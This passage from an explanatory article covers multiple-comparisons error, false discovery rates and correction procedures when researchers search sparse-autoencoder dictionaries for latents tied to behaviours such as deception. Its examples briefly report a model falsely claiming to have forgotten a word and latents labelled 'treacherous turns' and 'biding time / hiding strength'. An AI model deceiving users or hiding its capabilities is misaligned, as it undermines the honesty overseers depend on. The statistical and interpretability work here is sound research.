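# Multiple comparisons and false discoveries when searching millions of sparse-autoencoder latents

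## How researchers search a dictionary of latents for a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that people can understand. Each part is a *latent*, and all the latents that one sparse autoencoder learns at one place in a model form its *dictionary*. Researchers search dictionaries for latents that go with a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request, reasoning step by step or deceiving a user. A dictionary holds thousands or millions of latents, but a search may use a few dozen prompts or fewer. When researchers test so many latents on the same small set of data, some will fit it well by luck, a problem statisticians call multiple comparisons.

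### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. There are too many of these directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, and the arrangement works only because few concepts are active at once.

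A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector **x** by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero. The output **z** has one entry per latent, and usually far more entries than **x** has. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum: every latent has a fixed direction in activation space, and its activation determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction **x̂**. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible. Written out entry by entry, the standard version that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give is

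$$\text{loss} = \text{average over inputs of } \Big( \sum_{i} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} z_j \Big)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the entries of the activation vector. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by λ, a constant that sets how heavily activity is penalised. Because of this penalty, most latents are inactive on any given input. Training tends to leave a latent at exactly zero unless activating it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

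Later designs set inactive latents to zero more directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and zeroes the rest. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it.

Lieberum and colleagues also note that many papers use "feature" for both the learned units and the concepts a model is supposed to represent. Calling the learned unit a "latent" leaves open whether it matches any concept, which is what researchers are trying to find out when they search.

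### How large the dictionaries are

Bricken and colleagues worked with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, all for a one-layer model. Within a year, dictionaries had grown to millions of latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

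The number of usable candidates is lower than these totals because some latents are dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. About 65% of Claude's 34 million latents were dead, compared with 7% of GPT-4's 16 million, so the GPT-4 dictionary had more live latents (about 15 million, compared with about 12 million for Claude).

Publicly available dictionaries are smaller. Gemma Scope, built for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the same range for the Gemma 3 models, with targets of 10 to 150 active latents per token. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

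A search can still be large when each dictionary is small, because a researcher who does not know which layer matters may search them all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one dictionary of about 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. The whole Gemma Scope release has more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap.

### One search, step by step

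Suppose a researcher wants to find a latent for deception and has 50 prompts to do it with.

The prompts form a *contrast set*, two groups that differ in the behaviour. In 25 of them the model deceives someone (for example, it plays a car dealer hiding a fault from a buyer), and in the other 25 it answers comparable questions honestly. Published searches often use fewer than fifty prompts. Templeton et al. often used a single prompt or a handful. In one case they asked the model four questions about itself, such as how it feels, and kept the latents that were strongly active on those but inactive on a question about the weather. He et al. looked for a refusal latent using one exchange, in which the assistant declines to explain how to hack a computer.

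Next the researcher runs each prompt through the model, records the activation vector of every token at the chosen layer, and passes the vectors through the encoder. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a 40-token prompt becomes a table of 40 rows and 16,384 columns, nearly all zeros. Larger dictionaries produce even sparser tables. If 300 latents are active per token, fifty such prompts yield at most 600,000 nonzero entries, so at least 98% of the latents in a 34-million-latent dictionary would never activate. That could still leave hundreds of thousands of candidates.

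Prompts differ in length, and deception is not confined to one particular token, so the researcher pools each latent's activations into one number per prompt. A common choice is the maximum. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to search for reasoning latents because it is less sensitive to text length and repeated cues. With the maximum, a single word is enough to give a latent a high value for the whole prompt. An average over tokens would favour latents that are active on more of the prompt. Either method produces a table with 50 rows, one per prompt, and a column for every latent.

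The researcher then scores each column by how well it separates the deceptive prompts from the honest ones. The most widely used scores include Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between the two group means by the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar a_{\text{honest}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

When the groups are the same size, the pooled spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. The scores can be compared using a hypothetical latent that is active on 10 of the 25 deceptive prompts and 1 of the 25 honest ones, with a strength of 1 whenever it is active.

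| Score | What it measures | Value for this latent |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average activation on deceptive prompts minus the average on honest ones | 0.36 |
| Cohen's *d* | The same difference in units of the spread within groups | 0.95 |
| Correlation | How closely the activation follows a label of 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest | 0.43 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random deceptive prompt has a higher activation than a random honest one, with ties counting half | 0.68 |
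| Frequency ratio | Share of deceptive prompts with the latent active, divided by the share of honest ones | 10 |

By convention a *d* of 0.8 or more is a large effect, and a tenfold ratio sounds decisive. Yet an AUROC of 0.68 is not very far from the 0.5 of a coin toss, since the latent is silent on most of the deceptive prompts too. And the ratio hangs on a single honest prompt: had the latent been active on two, it would have halved. (Ma and colleagues, who ranked by *d* and checked the result with AUROC and a frequency ratio, did get consistent results across the three.)

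Researchers then rank the latents and set almost all of them aside. Ma et al. kept the 100 latents with the highest *d*. He et al. kept those active on at least five tokens of the refusal, tried each one for *steering* (adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes), and selected the most effective. Gao et al., who wanted to grade dictionaries rather than explain a behaviour, fitted a simple classifier to each latent for 61 classification tasks and recorded the best result for each task. In such cases, the published number comes from the best of a very large number of latents.

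Finally, the researcher reads the texts on which the top few latents are most active and writes a label for each latent. Much of this work is now automatic. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) show a language model 40 short passages that activate a latent and ask it for a description, which costs about $200 per million latents. Templeton and colleagues found that labels like these made all their search methods much more effective, because they could see at a glance what each latent seemed to represent. Their searches found latents with labels such as "treacherous turns" and "biding time / hiding strength". They warned against reading much into the fact that these latents exist, since a model can represent lies without being disposed to tell them.

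All of this is *exploratory search*, in which the researcher scores a whole dictionary without predicting which latent or concept will stand out. In a *targeted test*, the researcher expects one concept or mechanism and checks for it with a tool chosen for that purpose, such as a probe (a classifier trained on activations), a patch (activations copied from one run of the model into another) or an ablation (removing a component to see what changes).

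Exploring is useful because it can turn up latents nobody would have thought to test. When Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, Templeton and colleagues looked at which latents were active just before the answer and noticed one for internal conflict. When they raised its activation to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word. They say they might not have predicted that latent's role beforehand.

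### What counts as a false discovery

Researchers test a single latent against a *null hypothesis*, here that its activation has the same distribution on deceptive and honest prompts. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The invented latent was active on 11 prompts, 10 of them deceptive. If activity were unrelated to deception, at least 10 of the 11 would be deceptive about once in 430 tries, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0023. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it fits the definition above only if the researcher picked the latent before seeing any scores.

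A researcher who declares a discovery whenever the p-value falls below some threshold will sometimes do so when the null hypothesis is true. This error is called a *false positive*, or false discovery. The table below shows a hypothetical search of 10,000 latents, 40 of which really differ between deceptive and honest prompts.

| | Declared a discovery | Not declared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference | 20 (false discoveries) | 9,940 | 9,960 |
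| Real difference | 30 (true discoveries) | 10 (missed) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 0.2% of the latents with no real difference passed the test, but there were so many of these latents that they make up 40% of the discoveries. In a real search, the researcher sees only the bottom row.

Two error rates apply to a set of tests like this one. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false discovery in the set. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of declared discoveries that are false, counting the share as zero when a search declares none. The 40% in the table is the share in one search, and the FDR is the average of that share over many repetitions with new prompts. Correction procedures can hold either rate below a chosen level. The family-wise rate is the stricter standard and suits a claim that one wrong latent would invalidate,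 while the FDR suits a shortlist that someone will test further.

### How a top-ranked latent can mislead

The top-ranked latent may be a *chance match*, meaning that it correlated with deception in these 50 prompts through sampling luck and would not do so in 50 new ones. P-values and the two error rates address only this kind of error.

It may instead be a *confounded match*, which activates reliably on the deceptive prompts because it tracks something else they share. If most of the deceptive prompts contain the word "secret", a latent for that word will score well, both on these prompts and on new ones written in the same way. The table above counts it as a true discovery because its activation does differ between the groups, and adding more prompts of the same kind lowers its p-value. The same problem arises with reasoning text. Ma and colleagues point out that worked-out answers differ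 from direct ones in their recurring words, such as "Wait", "But" and "Let", as well as in the reasoning. Templeton and colleagues often found that the most active latents on a prompt had to do with syntax, punctuation or particular words, and they filtered these out with negative prompts, which works for the confounds a researcher has thought of.

Another possibility is that the *label is wrong*. The latent may be reliably linked to the deceptive prompts but not represent what its name suggests, because the name usually comes from a few passages where the latent is most active. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples alone often describe those examples accurately but miss the rest of the latent's activation range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this complaint about the best-known latent, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, arguing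 that most of the text it is active on has nothing to do with the bridge. A latent that someone labels "deception" after reading five passages about swindlers could also be active, at lower strengths, on text about poker, stage magic and surprise parties.

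## How many latents match a behaviour by chance

Before running any prompts, a researcher can estimate how many chance matches to expect. The estimate depends on the number of latents searched, the number of prompts and how often the latents are active. In the simplest case, no latent in the dictionary is related to deception, so every discovery is false.

### Counting the false positives

If the researcher tests M such latents at a p-value threshold of α, each has a probability α of passing, so the expected number of false positives is M × α.

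| Latents tested | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (one small dictionary) | 819 | 164 | 16 |
| 425,984 (one such dictionary at each of 26 layers) | 21,299 | 4,260 | 426 |
| 34 million (the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary) | 1.7 million | 340,000 | 34,000 |

This holds even if the latents are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Independence does matter for the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. If the tests are independent, this rate is 1 − (1 − α)^M, which is already close to 1 for 16,384 latents at α = 0.001.

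The invented latent from the previous section, active on 10 deceptive prompts and 1 honest one, had a p-value of 0.0023, which would be reasonable evidence if the latent had been chosen in advance. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents unrelated to deception, each active on 11 of the 50 prompts, about 38 would do at least as well by chance. Enkhbayar (2025) similarly warns in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that a search of 32,000 latents might find hundreds that seem to track the sentiment of a text, and that most of them could be false. At α = 0.01, about 320 of 32,000 unrelated latents would pass by chance.

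*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a dead fish that appeared to show brain activity in an MRI scanner. It includes a small experiment that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT language model with random weights. Some of the main directions of variation in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to pass that threshold. Each correlation was weak, and correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them.

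### How good the best chance match looks

A researcher who got 34,000 discoveries would probably suspect a problem. But most searches report only the few top-ranked latents, so it is more useful to know how strong the best chance match will be.

A latent's activations on n prompts form a vector in n-dimensional space once their average is subtracted, and so do the 1-or-0 labels. The correlation between the activations and the labels is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A latent unrelated to the labels gives a vector that points in a random direction.

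In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the probability of any given departure from a right angle falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For n prompts, the probability that one unrelated latent has a correlation stronger than r, positive or negative, is roughly (1 − r²)^((n−2)/2). Among M latents, the expected number that strong is M times this. The best match should lie near the point where the expected number drops to one, and solving for r gives

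$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{1 - M^{-2/(n-2)}}$$

*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) proves that, with three or more prompts, the largest correlation, positive or negative, approaches this value as M grows. The proof assumes that the latents are independent and that their activations follow a bell curve. The label can have any distribution, so it can be yes-or-no.

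| Independent prompts | 16,384 latents | 1 million latents | 34 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to Cohen's *d* of about 2, far above the 0.8 threshold for a large effect. Even with 200 prompts, the best match among 34 million unrelated latents would exceed that threshold.

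The figure for 20 prompts is so high because a latent can be above or below its average on 20 prompts in only about a million (2²⁰) ways. If 34 million latents took on these patterns at random, each pattern would occur about 32 times, including the one that is above average on every deceptive prompt and below average on every honest one. With 50 prompts there are about 10¹⁵ patterns, so a perfect match is very unlikely, though many latents will come close.

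The number of prompts matters much more than the size of the dictionary, because M enters the formula only through its logarithm. At 50 prompts, increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 34 million (about 2,000 times as many) raises the highest chance correlation from 0.58 to 0.72. With 34 million latents, increasing the number of prompts from 50 to 200 lowers it to 0.40.

The result also varies little from one search to the next. Zhang gives a correction for finite samples, which puts the typical maximum for 34 million latents and 50 prompts at 0.70, with nine searches in ten falling between 0.67 and 0.73. So a correlation of 0.65 in such a search is no evidence at all, while one of 0.85 would be hard to put down to luck. (A real latent that comes top has usually had some luck as well, so its score tends to shrink on fresh prompts.)

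Statistics texts often give a simpler formula, √(2 ln M / n). It is accurate at 1,000 prompts, where it gives 0.19, but too high at 50, where it gives 0.83. M^(−2/(n−2)) equals e^(−x), where x = 2 ln M / (n − 2). The simpler formula replaces e^(−x) with 1 − x (and n − 2 with n), which works when x is small. At 1,000 prompts x is 0.035, but at 50 it is 0.72, where e^(−x) is 0.49 and 1 − x is only 0.28. Below about 35 prompts the simpler formula gives a chance correlation above 1, which is impossible. A researcher who used 0.83 as the benchmark at 50 prompts would dismiss a latent with a correlation of 0.8, even though chance very rarely produces one that high.

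### What changes when latents are sparse

Real latents are zero on most inputs, so their activations do not follow a bell curve, and this limits how high their correlations can go. In a contrast set with equal groups, a latent that is active on k of the n prompts cannot have a correlation above √(k/(n − k)), even if all k prompts are deceptive and it is equally active on each. With 50 prompts, a latent active on 5 can reach at most 0.33, and a latent must be active on at least 17 to reach 0.7.

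How many latents are active that often depends on the dictionary. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, 100 of them active on each token, an average latent is active on 0.6% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered at random, it would be active somewhere in about 22% of 40-token prompts, or 11 prompts out of 50. Activity is also very uneven across latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents and found that the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of all the activation on an input. So a small dictionary has some latents that are active often enough for the formula to be reasonably accurate.

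A latent that never activates on the contrast set cannot match the behaviour and should not count as a test. The fifty prompts of the previous section could activate at most 600,000 of Claude's 34 million latents. Using 600,000 as M cuts the expected false positives at α = 0.001 from 34,000 to at most 600. The highest correlation expected by chance falls much less, from 0.72 to 0.65.

Latents that are active on only a few prompts can look impressive in another way: every one of those prompts may show the behaviour. Suppose the contrast set has 10 deceptive prompts and 10 honest ones, and an unrelated latent is active on five of the 20. The first of the five is deceptive with probability 10/20, the second with probability 9/19 if the first was, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives the probability that all five are deceptive:

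$$\frac{10}{20}\cdot\frac{9}{19}\cdot\frac{8}{18}\cdot\frac{7}{17}\cdot\frac{6}{16} = \frac{252}{15{,}504} \approx 1.6\%$$

Out of 100,000 such latents, about 1,600 would be active on half of the deceptive prompts and none of the honest ones, so their frequency ratio would be infinite. Someone reading the active examples for one of these latents would find deception in every example and might well label the latent "deception".

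The same calculation gives the smallest p-value that a latent can possibly reach, which depends on how many prompts it is active on:

| Active prompts (of 20) | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.0054 |
| 8 | 0.00036 |
| 10 | 0.0000054 |

A latent active on only three prompts can never pass a threshold of 0.05, no matter how many of those prompts show the behaviour. The statistician R. E. Tarone pointed out that such a test cannot produce a false positive, so a multiple-testing correction doesn't need to count it. In *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues (2014) applied this idea to a search for structural fragments of molecules and proteins that are more common in one class than in another. The number of possible fragments grows exponentially with their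 size, but in some of their datasets the number of testable fragments, those common enough to reach significance, levelled off, probably because most large fragments were too rare.

Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to include a latent for it. Many of the latents that a bigger dictionary adds may therefore fire too rarely to test on a few dozen prompts.

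Dropping these latents does not bias the search, because the researcher can count how many prompts a latent is active on without looking at which ones are deceptive. Enkhbayar also filtered without bias, keeping the 512 most active of 32,768 latents before testing any of them for sentiment, but this risked missing informative latents that are rarely active. It would be a mistake to discard every latent that is inactive on the deceptive prompts and count only the rest, because that filter uses the labels and so is already part of the search.

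Sparsity also makes M × α an overestimate. A latent active on five of the 20 prompts has a p-value of 0.016 if all five are deceptive and 0.15 if four are, and no p-value between these is possible. Its chance of passing by luck at α = 0.05 is therefore only 0.016, and at α = 0.01 it cannot pass.

### Duplicate latents and extra dictionaries

Dictionaries contain latents that largely repeat one another. Zhang and Wang found pairs whose directions in activation space were almost identical, and this duplication was worst among the latents that contributed most to the total activation. Testing two latents that always have the same score amounts to a single test.

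Statisticians express this as an *effective number of tests*. Let α′ be the threshold for each single test at which the whole search has a probability α of producing at least one false positive. Then, as Sugiyama and colleagues define it,

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-\alpha')}$$

The effective number of tests is M for M independent tests, and smaller for tests that tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,000 latents unrelated to the behaviour consist of 100 groups of ten exact copies, so the effective number of tests is 100. At a threshold of 0.001 for each test, the expected number of false positives is still 1, but about one search in ten produces a batch of ten and the rest usually produce none. Ten similar latents at the top of a ranking are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence, even though they may seem to confirm one another.

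Geneticists face the same problem, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. In *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008) proposed counting one test for each block of linked variants, plus one for every variant outside a block. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* used a related method to reduce 7,519,176 variants to 431,896 independent tests, a factor of 17. If the number of tests for a 34-million-latent dictionary fell by the same factor, the highest chance correlation across 50 prompts would fall from 0.72 to 0.67.

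Blocks are harder to find in a dictionary than in a genome, because latents have no natural order like that of variants along a chromosome. Latents belong in the same block if their scores rise and fall together, which similar directions suggest but don't guarantee. In *feature splitting*, for example, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. If these are active on the same prompts, they are close to being one test. But if one is active on dishonest sales talk and another on dishonest emails, they can match a contrast set by chance separately, even if their directions are similar.

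Searching more than one dictionary increases the number of chance matches. A researcher who searches 26 layers instead of one has 26 times as many chances of a false positive at a given threshold, though the effective number probably grows by less because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

Training another autoencoder also adds tests, even at the same layer and on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random initialization. Across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one, and the least frequently active latents were the least likely to have counterparts in the others.

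The overlap seems to depend heavily on dictionary size. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in another of the same size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the matched share was 92% for dictionaries of 512 latents but only 54.5% for dictionaries of 32,768. At the larger size, almost 15,000 latents in a second dictionary have no close match in the first. Anyone who tries a second dictionary because the first returned nothing interesting should count the latents in both.

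### Prompts that are not independent

In these formulas, n is the number of *independent* observations, which is easy to overstate. Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts of 40 tokens each and treats every token as an observation. With n = 2,000, the highest correlation expected by chance among 34 million latents is 0.13. But tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a speaker and a style, and a latent active on one token is often active on the next. If it stayed equally active throughout each prompt, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the correct figure would be about 0.7. Pooling the activations into one number per prompt avoids this mistake.

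The same problem arises when a model answers each prompt many times. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, gave a small Qwen model 20 introspective prompts, such as asking what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones, such as asking for a recipe, and collected 100 answers to each. They searched about 32,000 latents for those more active on the introspective answers. The largest difference in average activation was 31.55. To find out how much of this could be luck, they shuffled the introspective and practical labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time, which averaged 1.43.

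They shuffled the labels over individual answers, however, which treats the 4,000 answers as independent. Only 40 prompts lie behind them, and whether an answer counts as introspective or practical depends entirely on its prompt. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size when each of the clusters has m members:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. With 4,000 answers, 100 for each prompt, the effective sample size is 367 if ρ is 0.1, 79 if it is 0.5 and 40 if it is 1. A latent that tracks the topic of the prompt will have a higher ρ than one that tracks incidental wording.

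This probably doesn't undermine the result. In the worst case, with ρ equal to 1, the differences under shuffling would be about ten times as large (the square root of 100), raising 1.43 to about 14, still less than half of 31.55. The contrast between musing about wonder and explaining how to change a tyre is too strong for luck to be a plausible explanation. A subtler contrast, with a largest difference of 5, would have looked just as safe against 1.43 but might have been due to chance.

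Templates can reduce n even further. Suppose a researcher writes ten templates, five deceptive and five honest, and fills in each one with five sets of names and details to get 50 prompts. A certain latent responds to a turn of phrase that appears in three of the templates and has nothing to do with deception, so it is active on 15 prompts. The probability that all 15 are deceptive is 1 in 12, because it only requires the three templates to be deceptive. If the 50 prompts were independent, the probability would be about 1 in 690,000.

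Such a latent is on the border between a chance match and a confounded one. It will keep matching when the researcher fills the same templates with new names but stop when the templates are replaced. The researcher therefore cannot tell from new names alone whether the match was luck.

Prompts from different tasks can cause similar problems even without templates. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts across eleven tasks to select latents. When they pooled prompts with different answers and lengths within a task, most of the typical association between a latent's direction and the model's output came from differences between those groups, not from variation within them. They therefore analysed each combination of task, answer and length separately. Although they had set aside 1,755 prompts for evaluation, this left at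 most eleven comparable prompts in any group.

### When chance stops being a plausible explanation

Turning the correlation formula around gives the number of independent prompts at which the best chance match is only as strong as the correlation that the researcher has observed:

| Observed correlation | 16,384 latents | 34 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 123 |
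| 0.3 | 208 | 370 |
| 0.1 | about 1,900 | about 3,500 |

These are break-even points, so a convincing result needs a margin above them. Correction procedures, such as Bonferroni's and permutation tests, determine how large that margin should be. The required sample sizes are still attainable. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences, and if those sentences are independent, the best of all 32,768 dictionary latents should have a chance correlation of about 0.07. A much stronger correlation has some cause other than chance, though not necessarily the one the researcher has in mind.

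Correlation is a poor guide for a latent that is rarely active, so it is better to count the prompts on which it is active. When the two groups are the same size, the probability that an unrelated latent's active prompts are all deceptive is at most 1/2 for one prompt and 1/4 for two, and each further prompt at least halves it. Among 34 million latents, or about 2²⁵, the expected number that match by chance with every active prompt deceptive falls to about one at 25 active prompts and 0.03 at 30. Among 16,384 latents, it falls to the same levels at 14 and 19 active prompts.

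All 30 prompts that activate the latent must also be deceptive. If one is honest, the expected number of chance matches at least that good rises back to about one. A latent that is active on only a tenth of deceptive prompts needs about 300 independent deceptive prompts to reach 30 active ones.

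## How to control false discoveries across a whole dictionary

A researcher chooses which error rate to control (the family-wise rate or the FDR) and a level for it, here 5%. The correction procedure then determines which latents to accept.

The table uses ten latents to show how the simplest procedures differ. It lists the latents' p-values from smallest to largest, with the threshold each procedure sets for each p-value.

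| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
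| 9 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without a correction, the researcher would accept the six latents with p-values below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five, and the other two procedures accept three.

### Bonferroni and Holm

Bonferroni's procedure divides α by the number of tests, M, and accepts every latent whose p-value is no larger than the result. Each unrelated latent then has a probability of at most α/M of passing, so the probability that at least one passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which cannot exceed α. This bound holds however the latents depend on each other, so the family-wise error rate is at most α even in a dictionary full of duplicates. With that many duplicates, the procedure is stricter than necessary because it divides α by M rather than by the smaller effective number of tests.

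Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer latents. It compares the smallest p-value with α/M, the next with α/(M − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example it stops at 0.009, which is above 0.05/7, so it also accepts three latents.

Holm's and Bonferroni's thresholds are almost the same in a large dictionary. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied Holm's procedure to 24,576 latents from GPT-2 small to find those associated with the model's mistakes on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". On 300 such prompts, 146 latents passed. For the last latent to pass, Holm's threshold was only 0.6% above Bonferroni's. They chose Holm over a procedure that controls the false discovery rate because they planned to interpret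 the accepted latents one at a time.

Both procedures need p-values that are accurate even when they are tiny. For 34 million latents, Bonferroni's threshold is about 1.5 in a billion. A *t*-test relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for a latent that is usually zero. If a latent is active at the same strength on five of ten deceptive prompts and inactive on all ten honest ones, a *t*-test gives a p-value of 0.004 instead of the exact 0.016.

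Exact tests may be unable to produce a p-value below the threshold. With ten deceptive and ten honest prompts, even a latent that separates the groups perfectly has a p-value of 0.0000054, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0000031 for 16,384 latents. For any latent to pass, the researcher would first have to bring the count below about 9,200 by leaving out latents that are active too rarely to reach significance.

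### The price in prompts

A threshold of 1.5 in a billion looks prohibitive, but the number of prompts needed to reach it grows slowly. For a latent whose true correlation with the behaviour is r, a standard approximation due to the statistician R. A. Fisher is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}}}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

Here z_threshold is how many standard deviations from zero a result must be to pass, and z_power is 0.84 if the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the latent. For r = 0.3, artanh(r) is 0.31. A single two-sided test at 0.05 has a z_threshold of 1.96, so the researcher needs 85 prompts. Bonferroni raises the threshold as follows.

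| Latents tested | z_threshold | Prompts needed for r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 85 |
| 16,384 | 4.67 | 320 |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 420 |
| 34 million | 6.05 | 500 |
| 34 billion | 7.08 | 660 |

Testing 34 million latents instead of one multiplies the number of prompts needed by about six. The tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), so dividing the significance threshold by ten adds a nearly constant amount to z². The number of prompts needed grows roughly with z², so in a large dictionary each tenfold increase in latents requires about 54 more prompts. The break-even point for this correlation among 34 million latents was 370 prompts, so the safety margin is about 130 prompts.

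These figures assume that prompts are independent and activations are roughly normal. They do not apply to rare latents, because in a balanced contrast set a latent active on fewer than about 8% of the prompts cannot reach a correlation of 0.3.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR instead of the family-wise error rate. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most αk/M, and accepts the first k latents.

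The rule amounts to estimating the share of false discoveries. If the researcher accepts every latent with a p-value up to t, at most M × t unrelated latents should pass on average. Dividing that by the number of latents that pass gives the estimate. In the example, five latents pass at a cutoff of 0.018, so the estimate is 10 × 0.018 / 5, or 3.6%. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 adds a sixth latent but increases the estimate to 6.8%, above the 5% limit.

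Whether a latent is accepted therefore depends on the p-values of the other latents. If the five smallest p-values had all been 0.018, the procedure would have accepted all five, though Bonferroni would have accepted none. The difference is greater in a large search. If 100 of 16,384 latents pass, the cutoff is 0.0003, a hundred times Bonferroni's.

Wang (2022) gives short proofs of the procedure's guarantees in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*. If the p-values of the unrelated latents are uniformly distributed and independent of each other and of the related latents' p-values, the FDR is exactly α times the share of tested latents that are unrelated. If no latent is related to the behaviour, every discovery is false, so the FDR equals the probability of making any discovery. With α = 0.05, the search will then return no latents 95% of the time.

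The guarantee applies only to the whole list. A list of 100 latents at an FDR of 5% might contain five false discoveries. If the researcher picks out the ten whose labels mention lying, all five could be among them.

### When latents depend on one another

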